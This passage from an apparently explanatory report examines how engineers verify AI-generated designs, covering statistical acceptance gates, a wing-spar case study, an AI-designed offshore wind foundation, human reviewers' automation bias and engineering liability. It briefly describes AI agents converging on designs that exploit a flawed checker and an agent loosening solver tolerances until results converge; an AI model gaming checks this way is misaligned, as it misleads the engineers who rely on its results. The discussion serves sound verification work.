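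A statistical gate is for outputs that are too expensive to check one by one. In Tan's hypothetical example, an AI system summarizes inspection records, and engineers review a sample to find out how far they can trust the summaries that score above a cutoff. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of finding no errors in *n* independent summaries is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Setting that chance to 5 percent gives the highest error rate that is still plausible:

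*p = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/n</sup> ≈ 3/n*

If the engineers find no errors in 100 summaries, they can be 95 percent confident that the error rate is below about 3 percent. They would need 299 summaries without an error to lower that limit to 1 percent, and 2,995 to lower it to 0.1 percent. Only summaries that the gate accepts count, so if it accepts half of them, the engineers would need a sample of about 600 to reach 1 percent. The count starts again with each new version of the model.

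These conditions rule out most one-off parts, because a single bracket doesn't belong to any population with an error rate. Generating 299 variants of it wouldn't help much, because variants from one search share most of their features and tend to fail together, so they aren't independent trials.

### A correct checker for the wrong rule

Tan distinguishes a checker's soundness, which is whether it correctly applies the written rule, from the rule's fidelity, which is whether it captures what the engineer needs.

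A sound checker that correctly calculates the stress in the thin upright blade and compares it with the limit will still accept the blade, even though it would buckle, because the rule expresses the requirement poorly.

Translating a requirement into a rule can also go wrong in less obvious ways. Somebody may copy a limit incorrectly, misread an ambiguous regulation or forget that a criterion applies at a particular load level. Mathematical proof can sometimes show that a checker is sound, but it generally can't show that a rule matches a requirement written in ordinary language, because ordinary language is too imprecise. To check the match, engineers can trace each clause of the requirement to a rule, try the rule on examples, or have somebody else derive it independently. A manager's signature on the rule records a decision but isn't evidence that the rule is right.

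The risk grows when AI agents revise a design until it passes the check. Zhang (2026), in *Harness as an Asset*, warns that if a company writes down a flawed constraint, such a system will converge on designs that reflect the flaw. Zhang recommends testing the checker on designs that experts know to be good and designs they know to be bad, then locking it so that neither agents nor ordinary users can change it. This test would reveal a missing buckling rule only if the bad designs included a blade that would buckle.

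Tan also works out when a gate improves on the process it replaces. Suppose the checker is sound and a fallback handles the rejected designs as well as the old process would have. The gain in the share of correct results is then:

*gain = A × (q − m)*

Suppose a gate accepts 80 percent of designs, and the old process would have got 3 percent of those wrong. If 1 percent of the accepted designs obey the gate's rule but miss the actual requirement, the overall error rate falls by 1.6 percentage points. If 5 percent do, it rises by the same amount. So how well the rule captures the requirement can matter more than how good the generator is. The old process's error rate on the accepted designs is hard to measure, because the gate may accept mostly easy designs, on which that process rarely failed. The share of accepted designs that obey the rule but miss the requirement usually can't be measured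 exactly.

### Seventeen tasks for one wing spar

Tan tried the framework on a 2.4-metre segment of a wing spar, the main beam inside a wing. The segment was tapered and made of aluminium, with holes to save weight and ribs to stiffen it. Tan divided the analysis into 17 units of work and fixed the criteria, tools and tolerances before starting. One unit had a deterministic gate, six kept established tools and ten relied on human judgement. In four of those ten, an AI system drafted something for a person to accept or reject, and in the other six it could only advise. No unit had a statistical gate because there was only one spar.

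The gate applied to the CAD program, which Claude Opus 5.5 wrote without access to the checker or to the reference program that an engineer had approved. The gate ran the program, loaded the resulting shape in a fresh process and measured its outlines, holes, ribs, areas and overall size. Tan had already tried the gate on 32 test cases, including deliberately damaged versions of the reference program, and it gave the correct result each time. Claude's first attempt passed all 23 checks. One success is little evidence of how often the model would succeed, but with a gate in place, the success rate affects only how long the work takes.

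A spar can have the correct geometry and still be too weak, so Tan checked its strength with a finite element analysis on three meshes, from 3,218 elements to 47,046. If the computed stress keeps changing as the elements get smaller, the calculation hasn't converged. Tan had set the limit for the change between the two finer meshes at 5 percent of the finest result.

| Part of the spar | Stress, medium mesh | Stress, fine mesh | Change |
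|---|---|---|---|
| Web (the upright plate) | 177.5 MPa | 183.9 MPa | 3.5% |
| Flange (the strip along its edge) | 182.6 MPa | 246.5 MPa | 25.9% |
| Stiffening ribs | 98.4 MPa | 117.8 MPa | 16.4% |

The flange stress had grown by a third in a single refinement and, at that rate, would exceed the yield limit of 469 megapascals after three more. An engineer in a hurry would probably still have passed the flange, because the highest stress in the table was only 53 percent of that limit. The evaluation program reported all four stress criteria as not converged, so Tan's rules required a person to judge them.

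The cause was a gap in the written rule. Tan had expected an unreliable peak where the wall clamps the spar and had excluded that region, but the rule did not cover a corner at the opposite end, where the load entered the model through a rigid connection. The highest remaining stress appeared at that corner. Away from both ends, the flange stress changed by 0.2 percent between meshes, so the flange was probably fine. The stress in the ribs still changed by about 13 percent, even when Tan left out the areas near the flange.

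Tan didn't change any verdict after finding this out. A team that adjusts its rule after seeing the result can turn almost any failure into a pass, so it is worth setting the rule first.

The spar did pass the buckling check. The analysis predicted that it would buckle at 4.8 times the load, above the required 1.5, and this result barely changed between meshes. But the analysis assumed a perfectly straight spar, and even a slight bend can lower the load at which a real one buckles.

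This is slim evidence, since Tan devised the framework, ran the study and acted as the human judge, and nobody built the spar. Still, it shows that a procedure can withhold a pass from a result that looks comfortable, and that a gap in fidelity can turn up even in a careful, limited study. The procedure also leaves much of the work to people. If there were 150 generated spars instead of one, somebody would have to repeat many of the human judgements for each spar still under consideration.

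### The AI Engineer and its automated reviewer

Yu and colleagues gave software a larger role in deciding when a design is good enough. Their system, The AI Engineer, designed the floating foundation for a 20-megawatt offshore wind turbine. A language model turns a written request into a specification, then runs a chain of established engineering programs that lay out the structure, scale it up to suit the turbine, size its members and simulate it in wind and waves. The system also produces the drawings and a report.

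When a step fails, the system applies one of a fixed set of corrections. It repairs a bad mesh, changes the dimensions if the design breaks a limit, and loosens the solver's tolerance or applies the load in smaller steps if a calculation doesn't converge. Loosening the tolerance is somewhat questionable, because it makes the simulation less exact where the calculation is already difficult. Tan's procedure fixed its tolerances before the run and left unconverged results as they were.

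The baseline was TuQiang, a 20-megawatt demonstration foundation that more than 200 researchers and engineers had spent two years developing. The generated foundation needs about 5,110 tonnes of steel, compared with about 5,560 for TuQiang, and its estimated cost per kilowatt is 8.1 percent lower. In simulation, the design stayed within its limits for strength, fatigue and mooring loads. TuQiang's chief scientist and its foundation's chief engineer are among the paper's authors, so the team knew the baseline well, but the comparison isn't independent.

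An automated reviewer scores every candidate from 0 to 100 on five measures and combines them:

*score = 0.15 × capacity + 0.30 × steel + 0.25 × cost + 0.15 × ease of construction + 0.15 × fatigue life*

The search stops when a design scores at least 85 overall and at least 60 on each measure. Steel and cost make up 55 percent of the score and fatigue life only 15 percent. A design that scored 60 for fatigue life and full marks for everything else would get 94 overall, higher than the winning design's 91. The reviewer runs no simulations of its own, and the system checks strength and stability separately.

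Yu and colleagues then submitted the winning design to the China Classification Society, which sets and applies technical rules for ships and offshore structures. The society's experts asked three rounds of questions, first about the reasons for the design and its stability, then about strength and fatigue, and finally about the moorings and extreme weather. The team supplied further analyses and revised the design, and the society granted approval in principle. The system had logged every step, so the team could trace each question to the calculation behind the disputed figure.

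This check was fully independent, since the specialists had no part in the search and could ask about anything. It is good evidence that an AI agent's concept can satisfy professional reviewers after some revision.

Yu and colleagues draw a second conclusion, which the evidence doesn't support. They call the automated reviewer "a faithful predictor of third-party certification" and say the system can now explore thousands of candidates with confidence in its threshold. But the society judged one design. If *n* designs all pass, the lowest pass rate that is still plausible at 95 percent confidence is 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup>:

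| Designs submitted, all approved | Lowest plausible pass rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 59 | 95% |
| 299 | 99% |

A single approval is therefore consistent with a reviewer whose preferred designs would fail 95 percent of the time. That is unlikely, given how much analysis the design had already passed, but one trial can't rule it out.

The society also saw no design that scored below 85, so nobody knows whether it would have rejected one. It would probably have approved many, because Yu and colleagues set the threshold at the 90th percentile of projects that had already passed regulatory review. About nine in ten approved projects therefore score below it. The threshold seems to identify designs that are unusually light and cheap for their class, which is useful but different from predicting approval.

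As a second piece of evidence, Yu and colleagues scored 11 existing projects against published classification rules and compared the results with the reviewer's scores. The rank correlation was 0.717, but with only 11 projects, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.9. The researchers also based their scores on their own reading of the rules, not on regulators' decisions.

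In Tan's terms, the reviewer is a statistical gate that nobody has calibrated. A fairer test would be to give the society designs from both above and below the threshold, without their scores, and see whether its decisions matched the scores. Reviewing even 20 such designs would be far more informative than reviewing one, though each review takes much expert time.

The approval covers only the concept. People will do the remaining work, which includes detailed design, welding plans, inspection during construction and final certification. Yu and colleagues ran no wave-tank tests, which they say are needed to assess breaking waves and violent impacts on the hull. Most of their main figures come from single simulation runs. They also note that the language model may make different choices if the system is run again, and they recommend repeated runs before submitting a design to a regulator.

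### Testing the part itself

A physical test is the most independent check because it doesn't use a model of the part. If somebody made the thin upright blade and started hanging a 500-newton load from it, the blade would buckle before the load reached 400 newtons, even if the engineer had never thought of buckling. But a load test can reveal a failure only if it applies the load that causes it. If nobody pushes the blade sideways, the test won't show what happens when a person leans on it.

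NASA's *Guidance on Strength, Fatigue, and Fracture Control Requirements* (2024), a handbook for printed spacecraft parts, defines several kinds of load test relative to the limit load, the highest load the part is expected to bear in service.

| Test | What the engineers load | How hard | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype | A copy that will never fly | Up to the limit load times the safety factor against breaking | A weak design |
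| Protoflight | A part that may fly | Above the limit load but below yield | A weak design or a badly made part |
| Acceptance | Each flight part of a design that has already qualified | Limit-load conditions | A badly made part |
| Proof | The flight part | The limit load times a set factor | A badly made part or a serious flaw |

If the bracket's limit load is 500 newtons and its safety factor against breaking is 2, a prototype must hold 1,000 newtons. This tests the design but can't show that the next copy will be as strong, so flight parts get their own tests.

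Material strength varies from piece to piece, so engineers base their calculations on a value that nearly every piece will exceed. At least 99 percent of pieces should exceed an "A-basis" strength, and at least 90 percent a "B-basis" strength, each with 95 percent confidence. If engineers assume nothing about how strength varies, the weakest of 299 specimens gives an A-basis value and the weakest of 29 gives a B-basis value, by the same arithmetic as Tan's statistical gate. They can usually test fewer specimens if they assume that strength follows a standard statistical curve, but the resulting value is reliable only if that assumption is right.

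### Printed parts

Many generated shapes need a 3D printer, and printing complicates these statistics. A printed part gets its material properties during printing, whereas an ordinary metal plate has them before it is cut. EASA's *Additive Manufacturing* (2025), the current guidance from Europe's aviation safety regulator, says these properties depend heavily on the material, the process and the configuration of the part. A strength measured on simple printed bars may therefore be wrong for a thin, curved strut. That may be why the simulation overrated McClelland's printed bracket relative to the machined one.

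EASA suggests testing the actual part when its shape is complex, either alongside simple specimens or instead of them. It acknowledges that engineers may struggle to apply realistic loads to a small, intricate part, and that the industry has no standard way to derive strength values from such tests. Generative tools make this harder because every new shape is a new configuration. A company that generates a new bracket for each aircraft can't build up a record for one design, as it could by printing the same bracket for ten years, so it has to argue that its earlier tests still apply.

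Flaws inside the metal are another problem. NASA describes pores left by gas or too much laser power, and places where the powder never fully melted, which are usually deep inside the part and hard to detect. For parts that need protection against fracture, engineers assume the largest flaw that inspection could miss is present, and must show that it won't grow enough to cause a failure within the part's service life multiplied by a safety factor. A lattice that blocks the inspector's view therefore has to survive a larger assumed flaw. A team could avoid some of these difficulties by making access for inspection a constraint in the design search.

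NASA does not assume that printed metals have an endurance limit, a stress low enough for a part to withstand indefinitely. Its handbook instead uses a fatigue limit based on at least ten million cycles. A bracket vibrating at 100 hertz completes ten million cycles in about 28 hours, so a fatigue test result for a part that will vibrate for years needs to include the number of cycles tested.

The handbook also assumes that the printed material meets NASA's *Additive Manufacturing Requirements for Spaceflight Systems* (2021), a separate standard for printed flight hardware. If engineers cannot satisfy the strength, fatigue and fracture rules, printing may not be acceptable for parts that need fracture control. In that case, NASA suggests options such as better inspection, stricter acceptance tests, another material or a redesign.

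In civil aviation, EASA requires printed parts to meet the same specifications for strength, durability and fire resistance as any others. This applies the workshop's principle to how a part is made rather than how it is designed. The evidence EASA asks for depends on what would happen if the part failed. For the lowest class, where a failure has no safety consequence, specific vibration tests may be unnecessary. So far EASA's printing policy covers early discussions with applicants and parts of low or no criticality, and EASA expects companies to work up to more critical parts step by step. The US Federal Aviation Administration issued guidance in 2023 for engine parts printed from metal powder.

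The A320 partition would be hard to place in the lowest class because it has to hold two flight attendants in a crash. After Airbus switched from printing the partition to casting it in an already qualified alloy, the shape still had to pass its crash test, but the engineers no longer had to establish the properties of a new printed metal.

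## Can people judge options they did not produce?

In Tan's study of the wing spar, ten of the 17 tasks relied on human judgement. Most projects that use generative tools will rely on it too, at least for the final choice. Human judgement protects people only if the reviewer can tell a good design from a bad one without having drawn either.

In experiments, people often pick good designs they did not produce, but their choices depend heavily on how the software presents the options. Most participants were students, so these results are a rough guide to what experienced engineers would do.

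### From drawing to choosing

In *Generative Design*, Saadi and Yang interviewed six designers who used commercial generative tools for products ranging from small brackets to large buildings. All six described the same routine. The designer states the objectives and limits, runs the tool, looks at the results, changes the inputs and runs it again. After enough rounds (one designer needed 37), the designer picks a result and refines it by hand.

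One designer learned from these rounds that an early study had left out some of the forces. Another learned that a single thickness was "driving the whole design decision" because it stopped the software from making the structure any lighter.

They also overruled the tool. One rejected a part because it had a suspicious narrow neck, and another thickened members that looked too thin. One turned down a design that would have saved a lot of weight because it looked badly made. Edits such as thickening can improve a part, but the software analyzed the unedited version, so somebody has to run the analysis again.

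Sometimes the designers simply trusted the result. One kept adjusting the inputs and then said, "I trusted at that point that [the design] was fine." Six interviews can't show how common this is, or whether the finished parts were any good.

### What a shortlist leaves out

Suppose a tool generates 10,000 brackets that all meet the stress limit, ranks them by mass and shows an engineer the lightest 12. Narrowing 10,000 designs to one takes about 13.3 halvings. The ranking accounts for 9.7 of these, or nearly three quarters, which leaves 3.6 for the engineer, however carefully they study the 12.

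Suppose also that 500 of the brackets have no hidden surfaces, so an inspector could check every part of them for cracks. If having no hidden surfaces were unrelated to mass, there would be a 54 percent chance that none of the 12 were brackets of this kind. If these brackets tend to be slightly heavier, the lightest of them might be the 300th lightest overall. The engineer would then choose the best of 12 brackets that are hard to inspect, without learning that the tool had also produced 500 that are easy to inspect.

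The engineer is therefore overseeing the ranking more than the designs, and needs to know what the ranking takes into account and what it discards. Looking at some of the discarded designs would help. A random sample of 60 would have a 95 percent chance of including at least one open bracket. A quality-diversity search would also help if someone had listed ease of inspection among its features.

### Pictures and numbers

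*Ceci N'est Pas un Drone* tested how the presentation of a shortlist affects people's choices. The researchers recruited 156 students, 29 of them drone hobbyists and 127 taking an engineering design course. Each student had to pick the best drone for jobs such as monitoring wildfires from sets of 2, 8 and 16 AI-generated designs. They saw each set as 3D pictures, as performance figures and as both. The researchers used simulated performance to determine the best drone, giving equal weight to hover time, maximum lift, carrying capacity and cost.

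In the problem with two drones, the better one had an unusual shape. The published statistics imply that these shares of the students chose it:

| What the students saw | Chose the better drone |
|---|---|
| Pictures only | 11% |
| Figures only | 97% |
| Pictures and figures | 65% |

About a third of the students who had picked the better drone from its statistics switched to the conventional one when they also saw the pictures. Students generally preferred symmetrical drones with all their propellers on one level. One wrote of a drone with the best statistics, "I don't think it would actually work in real life."

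Adding pictures had a smaller effect in the larger sets. Among the engineering students, Cohen's *d* (the average difference divided by its spread) was 0.63 for sets of 2 drones and 0.30 for sets of 8 and 16. Among the hobbyists, it was 0.71, 0.52 and 0.37 for the same set sizes, though the last figure could be due to chance.

Students were also less accurate with 8 or 16 drones than with two. The researchers suggest that the larger sets overwhelmed them, which is plausible, but the study can't establish it. The chance of guessing correctly falls from 1 in 2 with two drones to 1 in 16 with 16 drones, and each set came with a different design problem.

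The students' doubts about odd shapes may also have been more reasonable than the scores suggest. The wildfire job required steady flight in crosswinds, which the researchers' score did not measure. The experiment therefore measures how often people agreed with the score, which may differ from how often they chose a drone that would work. The same distrust would have led people to reject the car with the drooping rear, and might also have led them to reject NASA's evolved antenna, which worked despite looking like a bent paper clip.

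### Recommendations for a bracket

Software can also recommend one of the options. In *Adopting “blackbox” engineering advice*, Nandy, Herrera and Goucher-Lambert (2025) asked 90 people, mostly engineering students, to choose between pairs of jet-engine brackets. Participants could rotate each bracket, see how it deformed under load and compare its performance on a graph. The interface also marked one bracket as the AI's suggestion.

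The researchers had ranked the brackets in advance. They gave the Pareto front the first rank, removed those brackets, gave the next front the second rank, and so on. Of the 30 pairs, 21 had a clear winner, and the AI suggested the right bracket in 15 of them and the wrong one in 6. In the other nine pairs, both brackets had the same rank and the suggestion was arbitrary. The first experiment used two objectives, low mass and low deformation, and the second added printing time. The table gives the median results:

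| | Two objectives | Three objectives |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 33 | 57 |
| Followed the AI when one bracket was better | 57% | 62% |
| Followed the AI when neither was better | 78% | 44–45% |
| Chose the better bracket | 76% | 75–76% |

The pairs in which neither bracket was better on every objective matter most for generative tools, because a tool that returns a Pareto front offers only such choices. With two objectives, participants followed an arbitrary suggestion 78 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance. They did so mostly when the trade-off between the brackets was large and hard to assess. A tool that highlights one design on the front could therefore largely determine which design the engineer chooses.

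With three objectives, the suggestion had no detectable influence. The extra objective may not be the reason, because the experiments also differed in their brackets and dates (August 2021 and November 2023).

When one bracket was better, participants followed the AI too little. In the first experiment, they chose the better bracket only 73 percent of the time when the AI suggested it. Their overall accuracy was 76 percent, slightly above the 71 percent they would have achieved by always following the AI. Nandy and colleagues had no group that worked without suggestions, so the results don't show whether the AI helped.

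### Confidence and skill

Chong, Kotovsky and Cagan (2022) studied who follows bad advice in *Are Confident Designers Good Teammates to Artificial Intelligence?* They showed 100 mechanical engineering students trusses (frames made of straight bars) and asked for the next change that would most improve each truss's strength for its weight. For each truss, students chose a change, saw the AI's suggestion, made a final choice and learned whether it had helped. Over the first 20 problems, the AI was right 80 percent of the time for half the students and 20 percent for the others.

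The task was hard; before seeing any advice, students chose a helpful change only about a third of the time. Among students with the poor AI, the less confident ones relied on it more, although it was usually wrong. Students' actual skill was almost unrelated to how much they relied on it (correlation of −0.04).

Bad advice can lower a person's confidence, which might explain part of this pattern. But confidence before the first problem also predicted reliance on the poor AI, so this can't be the whole explanation. Carnegie Mellon University's *Human & AI Hybrid Teams* describes a vicious cycle in which people blame themselves for the AI's poor performance, lose confidence and keep relying on it. An engineer reviewing a shape unlike any they have designed may be in a similar position, since they have little experience for judging the software's recommendation.

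AI advice can also harm people who were doing well without it. In the experiment in *A cautionary tale about the impact of AI on human design teams* (Zhang, Raina and colleagues, 2021), the design problem changed abruptly partway through. The AI improved the results of low-performing teams before the change, but it made high-performing teams worse both before and after it.

The reason is unclear. According to Zhang and colleagues, the AI reduced the mental demand on the high-performing teams and gave them an "illusion of success". In its summary, Carnegie Mellon University also mentions misplaced confidence but blames cognitive overload, which is nearly the opposite of reduced demand.

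Other teams have benefited from AI. In *Decoding the agility of artificial intelligence-assisted human design teams* (2022), teams with AI performed better, adapted better to disruptions and explored more of the possible solutions. *The Cybernetic Teammate*, a field experiment on product development, found that AI mainly improved the ideas people had to choose from, while human judgement remained valuable for choosing among them. Its participants were working professionals, so it helps balance the student experiments. The effect of AI advice evidently depends on the task, the quality of the AI and the people who use it.

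### Design fixation

A good reviewer also notices what is missing from a shortlist, but seeing the shortlist first can make this harder. People tend to reuse features of examples they have seen, even unsuitable ones, a tendency researchers call design fixation.

In *The Effects of Generative AI on Design Fixation and Divergent Thinking* (2024), Wadinambiarachchi, Kelly and colleagues gave 60 people with some experience of visual design 20 minutes to sketch characters for a chatbot. Everyone saw the same example, which had 14 distinctive features. A third worked without help, a third could use Google's image search and a third could use the image generator Midjourney.

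The researchers counted how many of the 14 features each sketch repeated. Using a statistical model, they estimated that a typical sketch repeated about 3.3 features when made without help, 4.6 with image search and 4.9 with the image generator. Sketches made with either tool clearly repeated more features than those made without help, but the difference between the tools is too small to blame AI in particular. People using the image generator also produced fewer and less varied ideas on average, though these estimates are much less certain. Some participants became fixated on the generator's pictures instead of the original example.

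Sketching a character is very different from designing a bracket, and the participants were producing ideas rather than reviewing them. Still, an engineer who looks at 12 similar brackets before thinking about the problem may find it harder to imagine a different kind.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviews the experiments on it and describes two kinds of error. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the machine didn't point it out. For example, an engineer might overlook buckling because the software raised no warning. In a commission error, a person follows a wrong recommendation, such as choosing the bracket the software highlighted even though the stress plot shows a problem.

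Parasuraman and Manzey's review found automation bias in experts as well as beginners, and in teams as well as individuals. Training and instructions did not prevent it. The review attributes the bias partly to attention. Complacency, a closely related problem, appears when other tasks compete with the automated one for a person's attention. This suggests that telling busy engineers to check generated designs carefully won't be enough.

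Much of this research concerns people who monitor automated systems, such as pilots, whose work differs from design review. An engineer reviewing a design usually has days to decide, and can run another simulation or ask a colleague. But engineers get few chances to learn when a tool is unreliable, because they may not find out for years that a bracket cracked, while a pilot often knows within minutes whether an alarm was right. The findings probably apply better to quick reviews of many designs, such as sorting through 150 brackets between other jobs, than to a week spent studying one bracket.

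There is little direct evidence about engineers. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) examined 22 studies of how people rely on AI. Twenty used lay people or crowd workers, and about a third used simulated AI systems. The bracket experiments also show that people sometimes ignore good advice, so teaching engineers to distrust software in general could make their decisions worse.

### Circuits that nobody could explain

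Reviewers face a harder problem when they can't tell how a design works. In 1996, Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex evolved a circuit to distinguish a 1-kilohertz tone from a 10-kilohertz one. He used a chip with logic cells that software can rewire, and tested each candidate on the real chip instead of in a simulator. The circuit could use 100 cells and had no clock, the regular pulse that keeps most digital circuits in step. After a few thousand generations, it could tell the tones apart.

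To find out how the circuit worked, Thompson held individual cells at a constant value. Only about a third of the cells mattered. A few of these had no wired path to the output, yet the circuit performed worse when they were held constant, so they must have affected it through some physical side effect.

The circuit had come to depend on the chip it evolved on. The same layout worked less well on another part of the chip, and it was reliable only within the range of about 10 degrees Celsius in which it had evolved. The evaluator's scores were accurate because they came from real hardware, but they covered only one small part of one chip in one laboratory.

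A more recent example is a December 2024 paper on wireless chips in *Nature Communications*, from Kaushik Sengupta's group at Princeton University. Part of such a chip is patterned metal that guides and combines high-frequency signals. Engineers usually build these patterns from familiar shapes such as lines and spirals. The group instead divided the area into small squares, each either metal or empty. They trained a neural network to predict how any pattern would affect signals, and used it to search for good patterns.

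The resulting patterns look random. Sengupta said that people cannot really understand them, but that they can work better than conventional ones. The group built some of the chips and measured their performance. Sengupta also warned that the software sometimes proposes arrangements that don't work, so human designers still have to catch them.

The Princeton patterns are much easier to predict than Thompson's circuit. Nobody can say what each patch of metal contributes, but an ordinary electromagnetic simulation can predict how the whole pattern will behave. A wiring diagram of Thompson's circuit would not have been enough to predict its behaviour, which depended partly on interactions between components that were not wired together.

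### Is testing enough?

Some engineers would refuse to use a design that nobody can explain. They argue that a test covers only the conditions somebody tries, while an explanation can also predict what will happen under other conditions. Thompson's circuit could have passed a thousand tests in a room at 25 degrees and still failed on a hot day. An engineer who knew that the circuit depended on subtle physical effects would have suspected this and tested it at other temperatures.

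An explanation also helps engineers decide what to test, since they can't try every combination of conditions. An engineer who knows that slender parts buckle under load can look at the thin upright blade and test it for buckling first.

The reply is that thorough testing is enough without an explanation, which can be wrong. For example, theory greatly overestimated the strength of thin shells, and engineers got safer limits from tests. Doctors also prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked.

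Testing is most convincing when the conditions of use are few and known, results change smoothly from one condition to the next, and every copy behaves the same. The Princeton metal patterns nearly meet these criteria. Doubling the input signal doubles the output, and the response to two signals together is the sum of the responses to each. Once engineers have measured a pattern across its range of frequencies, they can therefore calculate its response to any combination of signals in that range.

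Thompson's circuit fails these conditions because copies behaved differently and a change in temperature could stop it working. A bracket partly meets them. Its stress usually rises in proportion to the load, so engineers can learn a lot from a few tests, but it can buckle suddenly, and fatigue cracks may take years to appear.

In later work, Thompson evolved circuits on several chips at once, held at different temperatures, and the resulting designs worked under a wider range of conditions. He had to know that chips and temperatures vary, but he didn't have to explain the circuits. For safety, it may therefore be more important for engineers to understand the conditions a design will be used in than to understand how each part of it works.

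### What helps reviewers

The best-supported remedy is to make people think before they see the software's answer. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) describes experiments in which Buçinca and colleagues reduced overreliance by adding steps that interrupt quick acceptance of AI advice, although the tasks were not engineering ones. This remedy doesn't solve the problem completely. Chong and colleagues had every student choose a change to the truss before seeing the AI's suggestion, and the less confident students still relied more on the poorly performing AI.

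In design review, the equivalent is to commit to criteria before seeing the designs. If the engineer had written down that an inspector must be able to see every surface, the 12 lightest brackets would have failed immediately. If a criterion can be made into a fixed rule, a deterministic check will apply it more consistently than a tired reviewer. For other criteria, having them in writing at least makes it obvious when someone changes the standard to suit a favourite design.

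*Ceci N'est Pas un Drone* recommends showing fewer options at a time and letting designers work from the numbers before they see pictures. Showing the numbers first may not help much on its own, because many students who chose the better drone from its figures switched to the conventional one when they saw the pictures. Asking reviewers to record their first choice and give a reason for any change would probably help more. A colleague could then tell whether a reviewer switched because the picture revealed a real problem, such as instability in crosswinds, or only because the drone looked strange.

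Tools can also show nearby alternatives. Nandy and colleagues tested a simple version in their three-objective experiment by showing half the participants a similar bracket that the AI would have recommended. Seeing it had no detectable effect on their choices. An alternative that shows what a small change would gain and lose might be more useful. For example, the 7.75 mm aluminium arm looks less attractive once the engineer sees that another 24 grams would cut its sag by more than half. However, explanations can also make bad advice more persuasive. Tan cites a 2021 study by Bansal and colleagues in which explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct.

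The software could list the active constraints with almost no extra work, because the search already has this information. For the thin upright blade, the list would show that the design only just met the stress limit. The list should also name common failures that the software did not check, which would have exposed the missing buckling limit. The only evidence for this remedy comes from interviews such as Saadi and Yang's, in which designers worked out for themselves which limit was shaping the result.

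Another approach is to let people steer the software while it searches. Mao, Rafner and Sherson (2023), in *A Hybrid Intelligence Approach to Training Generative Design Assistants*, had eight architects train an assistant while using it to create office floor plans. The researchers wanted to make professionals more willing to adopt and trust such tools. Greater trust is an improvement only if the designs are trustworthy, and a study of adoption can't establish whether they are.

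*Exploring the Potential of Metacognitive Support Agents for Human-AI Co-Creation* (2025) comes closer to measuring whether the designs improved. It involved 20 mechanical designers who knew Fusion but had never used its generative tool. Some worked with a simulated assistant, operated by the researchers, that prompted them to reflect on their work, and they produced more feasible designs than those without it. The study was small, but it suggests that some of the most useful help comes while a person is writing the specification, before there are any designs to judge.

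## Who answers for a design that an algorithm proposed?

Suppose a company sells a wall bracket rated for 500 newtons. A generative tool proposed the bracket's design, a thin upright blade, and marked it as passing every check, and the company's engineer approved it. A customer hangs 450 newtons from the bracket, it buckles, and the falling load breaks her foot. She could try to hold the engineer, the company or the software maker responsible.

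The company will usually have to pay the injured person, whoever or whatever chose the shape. An engineer who holds a licence could lose it. The software maker is the hardest of the three to hold liable, although a new EU law makes it easier. There seems to be no published court ruling, disciplinary decision or accident report about an injury from a generated part, so what follows mostly applies general rules.

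### What an engineer's signature means

In the United States, an engineer who signs and seals a plan asserts that they were in "responsible charge" of the work. The National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) says this means direct control and personal supervision from conception to completion. Reviewing finished drawings without having taken part in the design isn't enough. The engineer is therefore vouching for how they worked as well as for the result. Sealing a bracket without taking part in its design breaks the rule even if the bracket is sound, and a bracket's failure doesn't by itself mean the engineer broke the rule.

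Generative design only partly fits this definition. The engineer takes part from the start by choosing the loads, materials and limits. But NSPE also expects engineers to make the engineering decisions themselves or supervise the people who do, and no person decided where the blade's metal should go.

The closest thing to a precedent is *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice*, an opinion by NSPE's Board of Ethical Review. It concerns "Engineer A", who turned to AI after the colleague who normally checked the work retired. Engineer A used AI to draft a report on a contaminant and checked the key facts against journal articles. Engineer A also used an unfamiliar AI drafting tool to produce plans for groundwater infrastructure, but reviewed them only briefly. The client found that the plans had misaligned dimensions and lacked safety features that local regulations required.

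The board concluded that Engineer A acted unethically by sealing the plans without keeping responsible charge of the drafting tool and its output. It did not object to the tool itself. It compared good use of AI to directing an intern, where the engineer sets the guidelines and constraints, challenges the results, and accepts them only after understanding them. A careful generative study could meet that standard.

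The opinion gives less guidance on the blade. Engineer A's mistakes were obvious enough for a client to notice, whereas an engineer could study the blade's stress plot for an hour and find nothing wrong. A competent engineer should still have thought of buckling, because the blade is slender and the textbook formula takes a few minutes to apply. It would be much less clear whether they should have done so for a lattice with thousands of struts.

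The board was also inconsistent about disclosure. It wrote in its discussion that the AI had shaped the work enough to warrant telling the client, but concluded that there was no duty to do so unless the contract required it.

### What licensing boards expect

The American Society of Civil Engineers' *Policy Statement 573* (2024) gives the basic reason for keeping a person responsible, which is that nobody can hold an AI system accountable. Licensing boards have mostly taken the same view. In *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying* (2026), the Idaho Board of Professional Engineers and Professional Land Surveyors shared with its licensees a statement that NCEES, the national council of licensing boards, had adopted in 2025. Under the statement, engineers must check AI outputs independently and may not use AI to work outside their competence. Idaho had not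 made the statement a binding rule.

The North Carolina Board of Examiners for Engineers and Surveyors (2025) goes further in its AI guidelines, saying that an engineer must be able to reproduce the output without any AI program and must keep records of the data, methods and checks.

The word "reproduce" is ambiguous for a generated bracket. If the engineer has to arrive at the same shape by hand, hardly any generated part would qualify. If confirming the shape's stress and buckling load with ordinary analysis software is enough, the rule is demanding but workable, and it would have caught the problem with the blade. The guidelines also don't define AI, so it's unclear whether they cover a topology optimiser that isn't trained on data. That matters less than it seems, because the duty of responsible charge applies to sealed work whatever software produced it.

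In NCEES's *Licensure Exchange* (2026), Chantell Cornett, a public member of Arizona's licensing board, suggests that investigators who receive a complaint ask whether AI was the right tool, whether the engineer used it properly and oversaw it, and whether the engineer accepts full responsibility for the output. She describes US rules on AI as a patchwork and tells investigators to expect inconsistent guidance until the rules settle.

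Perhaps none of this applies to the engineer who approved the bracket. State laws exempt some engineers from needing a licence, often those who design products for a manufacturer. NSPE, which wants to abolish these exemptions, counts them in 53 US states and territories. A licensing board has little power over an exempt engineer, who has no licence to lose. The customer could still sue the engineer for negligence, but she would normally sue the employer, which is liable for its employees' mistakes at work and has more money.

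### What the manufacturer owes

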